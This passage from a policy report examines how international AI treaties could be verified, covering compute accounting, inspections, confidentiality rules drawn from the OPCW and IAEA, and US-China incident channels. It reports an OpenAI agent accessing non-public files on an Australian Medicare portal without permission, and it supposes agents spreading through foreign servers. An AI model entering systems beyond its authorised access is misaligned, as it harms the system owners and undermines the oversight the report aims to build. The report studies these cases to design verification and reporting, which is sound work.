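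Re-running proves that the declared work was real but not that the chips did nothing else, so Baker and colleagues pair it with *compute accounting*. Inspectors add up the compute in all the declared jobs and compare the total with an independent estimate from sensors. Hidden work could make the declared jobs seem needlessly slow, make the chips use more power than those jobs require, or produce a detailed pattern of power or heat that doesn't match them.

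The larger the data centre, the more precise its compute accounts must be. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a 10% error in a month's accounts could hide a 10^24 FLOP training run. At 100,000 H100s, a 1% error would be enough. Baker and colleagues say that small error bars may require a sensor on every chip, or millions of devices, and that one per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. They designed their approach to detect violations involving thousands of chips over several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. Enforcing that ban would therefore require more precise accounting than their toolkit, the best known, is designed to provide.

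A chip with secure built-in software could in principle sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model, which would be much more exact than a power-meter reading. But the chip's owner controls its surroundings and has a strong incentive to tamper with it. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this type. Fixing a hardware flaw may mean replacing the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that such features need two to five more years of development before they could withstand secret tampering by a state.

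Money has also been scarce. In early 2025, little or no work was under way on most of the specific technical problems that Baker and colleagues list. Two funding programmes that they mention offered $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million in 2025, which is small compared with the cost of a single large data centre.

### How many records to check

Inspectors cannot repeat a whole training run, but they may not need to. If a fraction f of the records is false and an inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

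chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The term (1 − f)^n is the chance that all n checks land on accurate records. If 5% of the records are false, a single check misses the fraud 95% of the time, but 59 checks all miss it only about 5% of the time, so the chance of detection is about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, which makes the method attractive for very large data centres.

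Small violations take many more checks to find. If only 1% of the records are false, the inspector needs 299 checks to reach the same confidence. Roughly 1% would be false at the site with 100,000 H100s if one forbidden run were hidden in a month's work and each record covered an equal amount of compute.

The formula assumes that the sample is random. In practice, the developer must seal the records before learning which ones the inspector will choose, or it could correct only those. The formula also assumes that a check always catches a false record. If a check catches one only half the time, the effective rate in the first example falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance that 59 checks catch at least one false record falls from 95% to about 78%. An inspector can only sample records that exist, so no number of checks will reveal a data centre that nobody declared.

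### Inspectors on site and people who talk

Physical inspection is the most familiar method and one of the most ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as "currently deployable" but says that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register, look for rooms missing from the plans and check seals and sensors for tampering, but they cannot see what the chips are computing. More demanding audits, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible by the standard that the paper cites.

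*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. The MIRI draft relies on such access for continuous verification at declared sites, with people and cameras there from the start. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off. Constant supervision has civilian precedents. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Governments would probably accept less supervision at their military data centres, and the draft allows less physical access to sensitive sites.

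Staff may know things that no sensor can detect. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Many people would have to keep quiet about a secret project of that size. A whistleblower programme needs protected channels and an incentive to use them. The American securities regulator pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite the Merrill Lynch case, in which three people who reported the misuse of customers' funds received $83 million after a $415 million settlement.

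A state could block its citizens from contacting inspectors, so both groups of researchers recommend regular in-person meetings. Such a programme could start before most of the technical methods are ready, but nobody knows how reliable it would be. A government might involve only a few loyal, closely watched people in a violation, and it could need even fewer as AI takes over more of the engineering.

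### What carries over from nuclear inspection

The IAEA combines many of these methods. Its central method is *material accounting*, in which inspectors check whether the material at a site matches the opening stock plus whatever arrived and minus whatever left. If material is missing, someone may have diverted it. The agency also uses site visits, environmental samples and satellite images. According to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues, more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals help to protect the record between visits. The agency also checks the design of new facilities for hidden rooms and pipes, and inspectors could check data centre designs in much the same way.

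*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's tools with possible AI counterparts one at a time, which is more useful than asking whether AI needs "an IAEA". *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes from the record of nuclear arms control that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties could be reduced to a level that states have managed before. This depends on preparation by researchers, who would need to develop affordable and secure ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and by states, which would need to set up an incomplete system early, with authority to close its gaps quickly once there was political will.

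Accounting for chips differs from accounting for nuclear material because using a chip does not consume it. A data centre could train a forbidden model and still have every chip in its rack at the next stock count. Inspectors therefore also need to account for hours of chip use, which has no close parallel in nuclear stock counts. Seals also help less with chips, because a data centre is useful only while its chips are running, whereas a sealed container of nuclear material can stay shut until the next inspection.

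Model weights are even harder to account for because, unlike plutonium, they can be stolen without anything going missing from the owner's stock. Inspectors can watch a developer delete its copy, but they cannot count the copies elsewhere. Verification is therefore more useful before and during training than afterwards.

The compute needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP when a treaty is signed would need only 10^22 a little over four years later. Below that level, the MIRI draft requires no report. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was worth about two years of average progress.

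In response, the draft restricts research on better training methods and lets its technical body lower the compute limits. Without the research restrictions, the limits would soon become ineffective, but verifying that nobody is developing better methods is much harder than counting chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They instead see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while others prepare defences, a more modest aim that better suits the available methods.

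Even the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on such tips too. It would then have to decide how far to trust evidence from a rival of the accused, and another body might have to rule on whether a gap in the accounts was a breach.

### Whether training compute still tracks capability

A compute limit makes sense only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable. This relationship was simplest when developers improved models mainly through *pre-training*, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text or other data. Developers now also rely on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well, and on giving a finished model more time to compute before it answers.

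The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so it takes this change into account. Its figures suggest that the separate limit for older models would have an effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that DeepSeek-R1, which is V3 with further training based heavily on reinforcement learning, took about 4 × 10^24 in total. The difference is imprecise because both numbers are rounded, but it is about ten times what the draft would allow for further training of an existing model.

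These figures also show how quickly a threshold can become outdated. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, from 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In 2025, Scher and colleagues described R1 as close to the frontier, although it had needed only about a fifth as much.

Reinforcement learning also complicates inspection. The model spends much of the training run generating attempts at its tasks, which involves the same kind of computation as serving customers. Methods that use data traffic or power draw to distinguish training from inference may therefore work less well. A treaty would need to specify whether the compute spent on those attempts counts towards the limit, which the draft's definitions leave unclear.

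A limit on training compute doesn't cover longer computation when a model is used, because the weights stay the same. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend may weaken their plan. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a proxy. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier work on verification accordingly lists the abilities of trained systems, along with the location and use of chips, as things governments need to know. A training limit is easier to defend as a trigger for testing models than as a measure of how dangerous they are.

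If a finished model could do dangerous work, such as research towards a stronger successor, inspectors would need to know what people were using it for. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring use much harder than detecting the creation of a new model. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models were capable enough for this to matter much, but that judgement needs revisiting with each new generation. Many AI companies already monitor how customers use their models, for instance to catch attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how comprehensive this monitoring is or whether it would remain reliable as models improve.

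## Keeping secret and dangerous information inside an agency

Inspectors who read training code, repeat parts of a run and interview staff will learn things that companies and governments want to keep from one another. Companies are already reluctant to share. *International AI Institutions* cites a concern that restricted access to data hampers research on digital technologies, and inspectors would ask for much more than researchers do. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification as a downside of the treaty they propose. Before states let inspectors in, they will want to know what the agency may collect, who will see it and what happens if it leaks.

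### Secrets with an owner and secrets without one

*Proprietary* information, such as model weights, training methods and the layout of a chip, belongs to someone. A leak mainly hurts the owner, who can estimate the damage and decide whether to allow disclosure.

*Hazardous* information is dangerous whoever holds it. A test transcript in which a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, or finds an unknown flaw in hospital software, would be unsafe to publish even with the developer's permission. A secret training method loses value as rivals catch up, and a software flaw becomes harmless once everyone has fixed it, but instructions for a weapon may remain dangerous for decades.

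Some information is both proprietary and dangerous, such as the weights of a company's model that could help someone build a weapon. A rule based only on ownership would let the company publish those weights.

Existing inspectorates have mostly written their rules to protect the owners of information. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that it learns during inspections. A draft guide on nuclear security that the IAEA (2025) circulated in October 2025 comes closer to a rule for dangerous information. It defines information as sensitive if its disclosure, alteration or loss could compromise nuclear security, no matter who owns it, and it covers access management, insider threats and incident response. But the guide is mainly about keeping information from criminals and other intruders, and an AI agency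 would also have to guard against its own member states.

### From collection to publication

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model, and the developer's government has to show the report to an international agency. The report contains scores, an account of how the developer trained the model, and transcripts in which the model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The system for chemical weapons is the most detailed precedent for handling such a document. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* contains the principles, and the *Policy on Confidentiality* (OPCW, 2017) sets out the procedures.

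OPCW inspectors may request only the information they need for their mandate, and they may not record unrelated facts they happen to learn. Under *managed access*, the inspected state can point out equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and irrelevant, and restrict access to them as long as it still demonstrates compliance. An agreement for each facility settles in advance which areas inspectors may enter and which records and instruments they may use. Inspectors may also have to change their clothes, clean their equipment or, as a last resort, leave the equipment behind. But if the inspectors still consider a fact relevant after full consultation, the state cannot keep it out of their preliminary findings.

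Governments also want some discretion over what they hide. An arrangement in the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* papers sent to the Senate lists only some of the measures the United States intends to use to protect security information and manage access. Inspectors may therefore learn of a restriction only when they encounter it, and a rival could easily mistake it for concealment.

Managed access works best when inspectors can get their evidence without seeing the secret. They can test a sample for a banned chemical, for example, without learning how the plant makes its legal products. In an AI company, the training code may be both the evidence and the secret. Wasil and colleagues expect inspections of developers to include interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly code reviews. The OPCW's definition of information covers anything inspectors perceive on a site.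 But inspectors still remember what they learned after they change clothes, and an improvement in training may be simple enough to describe in one sentence.

Once the agency has the report, it needs to classify it. The OPCW uses three levels.

| Level | Likely effect of a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial to the convention, a state, a company or a person | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
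| Protected | Substantial damage to the same interests | Inspection reports, unpublished production methods |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security, commercial secrecy or the convention's aims | Samples, site plans, process diagrams, lists of customers |

The definition of the OPCW's highest level mentions the convention's aims, so it could cover instructions for a chemical weapon. However, a state chooses the level for whatever it supplies, and the OPCW may not change that level without the state's written consent. If the state asks for a change, the OPCW has to make it. These rules suit trade secrets, because the owner knows best how much harm a leak would do. But if a government had marked the AI test report as Restricted and the agency's biologists later found the transcripts more dangerous than anyone had realised, the biologists could not raise the level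 on their own. For hazardous information, the agency's specialists should be able to raise the level at once, and no single government should be able to lower it.

The OPCW tries to remove as little information as possible from the sites it inspects. Documents needed only to inspect one site can stay there under lock and key. An AI agency could likewise leave model weights at each developer's site, because a collection of weights from every frontier developer would be a very attractive target for spies. The OPCW also tries to store information in a form that hides which facility it came from. This would work less well for AI because there are so few frontier developers that the size and date of a training run might identify the company.

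If inspectors leave a file on site, the party under suspicion keeps the evidence. Inspectors could detect tampering by taking away a *cryptographic hash*, a short string computed from the file. Recomputing the hash from an altered file would give a different string, but inspectors could not use the hash to recover a deleted file. The safest option for the hazardous transcripts may be for reviewers to read them at the developer's office, record a conclusion and take no copy.

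OPCW staff, whatever their rank, may see confidential information only if they need it for a particular task. The agency records each access, and for information at the highest level of classification it authorises access in writing, case by case. The state concerned gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance. States have even more control over which nuclear inspectors they admit. Under the model agreement reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA Safeguards* (2026), the IAEA tells the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications and nationality, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts the inspector. State officials may accompany inspectors but must not delay them.

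States sometimes share even classified information with international inspectors, under set conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets nuclear licensees give IAEA inspectors documents containing classified national security information. The inspectors must need the information for their work, a security office must authorise the disclosure, and the documents must carry a special mark.

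In AI, the harder problem may be what inspectors do after they leave the agency. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or will later. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years, although the annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no time limit. Five years is probably long enough to protect most training methods but much too short for weapon instructions. A government with something to hide could also use its power to reject inspectors to turn away the most capable ones.

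The chemical rules are least suited to hazardous information in what they require the OPCW to share with member states. The OPCW must routinely give every member the data it needs to be sure that the others are complying, including their declarations. A high classification affects how carefully members handle the data but does not stop them from getting it. This is reasonable for a treaty whose members want to check on one another, but applying the same rule to the full test report could send weapon instructions to every government in the agreement, including any that wanted them. Nuclear agreements are more restrictive. For example, Iran's agreement with the IAEA by default bars the agency from publishing what it learns or passing it to other states.

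An AI agency could share different versions of the report. Member states need to know that a model crossed a threshold, who tested it and what safeguards the developer has added, but they don't need the transcripts. The OPCW already does something similar. Its inspection reports contain only facts relevant to compliance, and staff can make them less sensitive before sending them to others. The short version will sometimes leave out too much, because a duty to warn other states may require giving them enough technical detail to protect themselves.

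Declassifying an OPCW document does not make it public, since publication requires a further decision. But the annex lets the organisation release any information if the state it refers to expressly consents, which would be a serious weakness for hazardous material. A government might agree to publish the transcripts out of carelessness or to get credit for openness, so an AI agency would need the power to refuse. It would also have to guard against companies calling embarrassing test results trade secrets. The OPCW's policy forbids states from using confidentiality to conceal violations, and an AI treaty could apply the same ban to companies.

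Outside scientists may still need to examine sensitive results. The OPCW can release confidential material to other organisations under conditions, for example by showing it on a screen during a meeting or requiring its return after a set period.

### After a leak

The OPCW's Director-General must investigate whenever a state alleges a breach of confidentiality or there is sufficient indication of one. He can suspend a suspect's access, pay or duties during the investigation, and must normally issue a progress report if it lasts more than three months. A former employee can lose financial benefits or the chance to work there again. After a serious breach, the Director-General can waive a person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

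Disputes between a state and the OPCW go to the Confidentiality Commission. It has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. The commission tries to mediate first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only when two states in dispute have agreed to arbitration.

A company whose secret has leaked depends on its government to bring the case, and the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff. A chemical manufacturer may be able to tolerate that risk because a leak might expose only one of its many processes. A frontier developer could lose the weights that most of its business depends on, so it would have good reason to resist giving an agency access without some promise of compensation.

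When hazardous information leaks, the urgent task is to limit the harm. Software makers may have to fix a flaw within hours, or suppliers of biological materials may have to watch for certain orders. The OPCW's Director-General can propose immediate action to protect the interests at stake, but the breach procedure is mainly for establishing who was responsible and how serious the breach was. An AI agency would need people who could start limiting the harm before responsibility had been established.

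### Inspectors with another employer

The OPCW's rules work only if inspectors are loyal to the agency. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons, and governments lent it many of its experts. IAEA teams working with UNSCOM exposed an extensive secret nuclear weapons programme that annual inspections of Iraq's declared sites had almost entirely missed (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The discovery led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and access. While the IAEA was preparing these measures, its Board endorsed their general direction but wanted the information collected and the whole verification process kept strictly confidential.

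Iraq had long accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The reports came after Iraq had already stopped cooperating, but they made it much harder to defend the commission as neutral. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December, the new body hired its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments.

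This problem would be worse for an AI agency. Many of the people best able to judge training code work for companies or governments in the United States and China, and what they saw during an inspection could be worth a lot of money and be useful as intelligence. The agency could employ them directly, but it would still need tips from national intelligence services. A sensible rule would be to accept the tips but give those services only the findings that all members receive.

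Scher and colleagues instead propose an agreement that supports independent verification by the United States and China, so neither country has to trust an inspectorate to be neutral. But a rule against passing findings to national governments makes little sense if those governments do the verifying, so each would have to rely on managed access and technical safeguards to protect its secrets.

### Getting an answer without seeing the data

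An *information barrier* is a device that makes a sensitive measurement and displays only an agreed answer. Researchers in nuclear arms control developed the idea for inspecting warheads. A detector measures the radiation from a warhead, a computer compares the readings with a standard, and a light turns green or red. The inspector never sees the readings, which could reveal the warhead's design. In an AI version, a sealed computer could run an agreed test on a model and show only whether the model passed.

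Both sides have to trust such a device. The owner may suspect that it hides a transmitter, while the inspector may suspect that its light is always green. One solution is for the two sides to build several identical devices together, choose one at random for the inspection and take another apart to check it.

A harder problem for AI is that the device can answer only a question fixed in advance, such as whether an object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. Testing whether a model is dangerous is much more open-ended, because skilled testers change their approach as they see how the model responds. A model could pass a fixed test and still give dangerous help to someone more persistent. Repeated questions also reveal more of the secret. Each yes-or-no answer can reveal up to one bit, so 20 well-chosen questions can single out one possibility among 2^20, or about a million. An agreement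 would therefore need to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

A *secure enclave* is an isolated part of a processor that shields data from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement about which program it ran. The developer could load its model's weights and the agency could load its test questions, without either seeing the other's material. This would be especially useful for hazardous tests, where the questions themselves may give clues to dangerous methods. However, enclaves have known flaws, so relying on one alone is risky. Large models also run on many chips, so the protection has to cover the connections between chips.

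A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. The developer can then prove that a model with those weights achieved a certain score on an agreed test, and anyone can check the proof.

The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more compute than the original calculation. Even if it took only a hundred times as much, a proof covering a training run of 10^24 FLOP would need 10^26 FLOP, the size at which Belfield would require companies to notify their government before training a model. Proofs about a small number of test answers are therefore more realistic than proofs about whole training runs. A proof also applies only to the model the developer committed to, so it doesn't show that customers are using that model or that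 the developer has no others.

Wasil and colleagues leave privacy-preserving hardware to future research, and note that it is not yet known how well some hardware-based methods work in practice. Even if the hardware worked perfectly, it would protect only the information that goes into a test. If the test produces a transcript with working weapon instructions, the agency still has to restrict who can read it, or agree beforehand to receive only a score.

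### Certifying regulators so that secrets stay at home

The secrecy argument for Trager and colleagues' certification scheme is that an international agency cannot leak information it never receives. American officials, for example, would read an American developer's code, while international assessors would examine US laws and whether the regulator had the staff and powers to enforce them. Hazardous test results could also stay in the country where the developer produced them.

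The drawback is weaker independent assurance. Assessors can confirm that a regulator has good procedures without finding out whether it applied them to the company its government most wants to succeed. In Iraq, even inspectors who visited the declared sites every year missed most of what was happening elsewhere. Assessors who dealt only with the regulator would have been less likely to notice it.

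The certifying body could regain some of that assurance by re-checking a random sample of the regulator's audits. Its assessors could work in the regulator's offices, leave all documents there and take away only a judgement on each audit. If a regulator carried out many audits and falsified one in ten, 20 re-checks would find at least one false audit about 88% of the time, assuming the assessors recognised every false audit they checked. But a country with two frontier developers might complete only a few important audits a year. The assessors would then have to re-check nearly all of them, and would see many of the secrets that certification was supposed to keep from them.

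## Reporting incidents and talking during a crisis

Audits and inspections take weeks or months. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's computers, or a thief copies the weights of a dangerous model, other governments may need to know within hours. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, points out that there is no shared infrastructure for reporting AI incidents across borders. *International AI Institutions* lists the nuclear notification convention and the WHO's emergency procedure as promising precedents, and they give some idea of how such a system could work.

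Governments have used three instruments to manage incidents and crises in other fields. A *notification duty* obliges a state to tell others what has happened. A *crisis channel* lets one government reach the right official in another immediately. States can also agree on *rules of conduct* beforehand, so that fewer encounters turn into incidents. People often use the word "hotline" for both of the first two, but a government can maintain a working hotline without having to report anything over it.

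### How the precedents work

| Precedent | Trigger | Deadline | Contact point | Required content | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | An emergency, as either leader sees it | None for sending; prompt delivery to the leader | Terminals in Washington and Moscow | None | None |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Rules always apply; reports follow a collision or damage | 3–5 days' notice of dangerous activities; none for reports | Naval attachés | "Appropriate information" about the incident | None for single reports; yearly meetings |
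| Nuclear notification convention, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety there | "Forthwith" | National contact points and the IAEA, at all hours | Time, place, nature, likely cause, expected spread | Prompt replies to affected states, where practicable |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | An event that may become an international emergency | 24 hours after the state has assessed it | National focal points and the WHO, at all hours | Test results, source, cases, deaths, measures taken | First reply within 24 hours if the WHO asks |

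The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. It began as a teleprinter link, which gave each side a written text to translate and consider. In 1971 the two governments also promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Lawfare recommends these two agreements as models for an "AI hotline" covering civilian and military systems, partly because Washington and Beijing could set one up without first settling their dispute over chip exports.

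The 1972 agreement dealt with American and Soviet warships that shadowed each other at close range and sometimes collided. It forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and requires ships on surveillance to keep their distance. Naval officers, rather than politicians, handle complaints and meet every year to review them.

Chernobyl shows how a state can delay disclosing an accident when it has no duty to report it. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the notification convention that September. It covers accidents at facilities run by companies as well as by states, but the state must report them.

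The health regulations have the most carefully defined trigger. A few diseases, such as smallpox, are always notifiable. For other events, national officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. An event is notifiable if at least two of the answers are yes. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 hours to notify the WHO, so the WHO may be told up to three days after the national authorities hear of the event.

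### Calls that nobody answered

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. The equipment worked, but China had no obligation to take the call and apparently saw no advantage in doing so.

Earlier calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline also went unanswered. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the research institute IAPS, Karson and Koh note that this happened after the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. On the separate defence line, either side must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call. An AI agent that spreads through other people's servers could do most of its damage in that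 time.

Karson and Koh propose putting an AI channel in civilian agencies, because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. They also want officials to use it for routine exchanges, so that they already know each other when a crisis begins. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that the two capitals need to talk regularly. Both suggestions would take little effort, but the unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 went to the hotline between the capitals, not the defence line, so moving a channel out of the military offers limited protection. Karson and Koh accept that no US-China channel is immune to political shocks.

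Rules of conduct depend less on the other side answering a call, because a ship's captain can keep a safe distance without one. But the talks that maintain the rules can still be suspended. China and the United States signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998, but meetings under it stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*.

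### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. OpenAI therefore took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia.

So more than half of the delay came before anyone could have reported anything. A notification deadline would not have shortened that part, but requiring developers to log their agents' actions and review the logs might have.

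The precedents differ on the rest of the delay. A hotline on the 1963 model sets no deadline, and nobody would use one to contact a head of government about a statistics portal. Under the Incidents at Sea model, officials would have exchanged information at some point and perhaps discussed the case at their next yearly meeting. The nuclear convention's model would have required the United States, as the state with jurisdiction over OpenAI, to notify Australia "forthwith", but only if the case met the convention's threshold of a release that could matter for safety in another country. The Australian review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data, so American officials could reasonably have decided that the case did not meet that threshold.

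The criteria in the health regulations would probably have covered this incident. It was unusual for an agent to enter a foreign government's system without permission, and an agent that could do this in Australia could do it elsewhere. Those two yes answers would have given the American authorities at most three days to report the incident after hearing about it. It is less clear which state would have had the duty to report. The regulations start from events on a state's own territory, and this one took place on an Australian portal but began with an American company's agent. An AI treaty could put the main duty on the developer's home state, since the victim may not have noticed anything.

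All of this assumes that the home state knows about the incident. In nuclear power, domestic law requires operators to tell the government. American plant operators, for example, must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that both the United States and China would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress set up such a system. The federation considers the existing public incident databases, including the OECD's, better suited to public accountability than to government use.

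The most useful rule for the Medicare case would therefore be the 24-hour deadline from the health regulations, applied to the company and counted from when its staff realise what has happened. OpenAI would have had to tell both its own government and Australia, and Australia would have heard 9 to 39 days sooner. Telling the victim directly is faster than going through two foreign ministries. Direct reporting is harder to imagine between rivals, because the US government may not want an American developer to describe its model's failures to China before American officials have read the report.

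A treaty would also have to settle whether an intrusion like this is serious enough to report. Karson and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response, which would exclude the Medicare portal intrusion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by VOA, expects the United States and China to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That focus would also exclude the intrusion. Triolo, by contrast, sees an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country as a likely trigger.

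A high reporting threshold keeps officials from receiving more reports than they can handle, but it can hide a series of small failures with one cause. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that a workable definition has to cover patterns of incidents, and that governments need to know what data each party holds at each stage. A model viewing some unpublished statistics once may not deserve an alert. But if the same model had entered similar portals in ten countries, each government might have seen a minor breach, and only the developer could have seen the pattern. A tiered rule would handle this better than a single threshold, with urgent alerts for serious harm and a monthly list of lesser cases.

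The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) says that harmonising incident management worldwide is challenging. Governments could at least start from a common form. Karson and Koh suggest building one from existing work, including the OECD's reporting framework.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency channel for AI since a summit near San Francisco in 2023. The first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally views American proposals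 for limits on a capability as "a trap". Both governments became more interested in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Five days later, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council published almost the same sentence the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI", as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*,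 China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but did not adopt it. The difference may not matter, although the two sides could later disagree about whether an ordinary AI agent counts as super intelligence.

The announcement omits nearly everything in the table of precedents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which gives a date for the next round of talks but none for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the two governments have not clarified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share. The summit produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly and colleagues observe, so the commitment rests on two short public statements. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency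 AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose.

Karson and Koh had already proposed a US-China channel that would fill many of these gaps. The US State Department would run the American end with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models from the main American developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's leading AI regulator. Both sides would use the channel voluntarily, send only technical facts, and avoid assigning blame. It would cover malfunctions, theft and misuse by private groups, while attacks clearly attributable to a state would be handled elsewhere.

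That last division is hard to apply because a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid cannot easily tell an escaped experiment from an attack. The other government may know which it is, and an early message could prevent retaliation. The channel would therefore have to accept calls about incidents whose cause is still disputed. Technical staff alone could not handle an incident affecting nuclear command systems, and VOA also quotes Melanie Sisson of Brookings as saying that both leaders should hear of one quickly.

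By the end of November, the governments had talked more but disclosed little about the channel. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for "alerting each other to serious incidents", and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

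The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that officials were preparing it as part of the two countries' trade talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who both work mainly on the economy, had led the September round. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior attention but also ties AI safety to tariffs and chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and Beijing objected. By December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was open.

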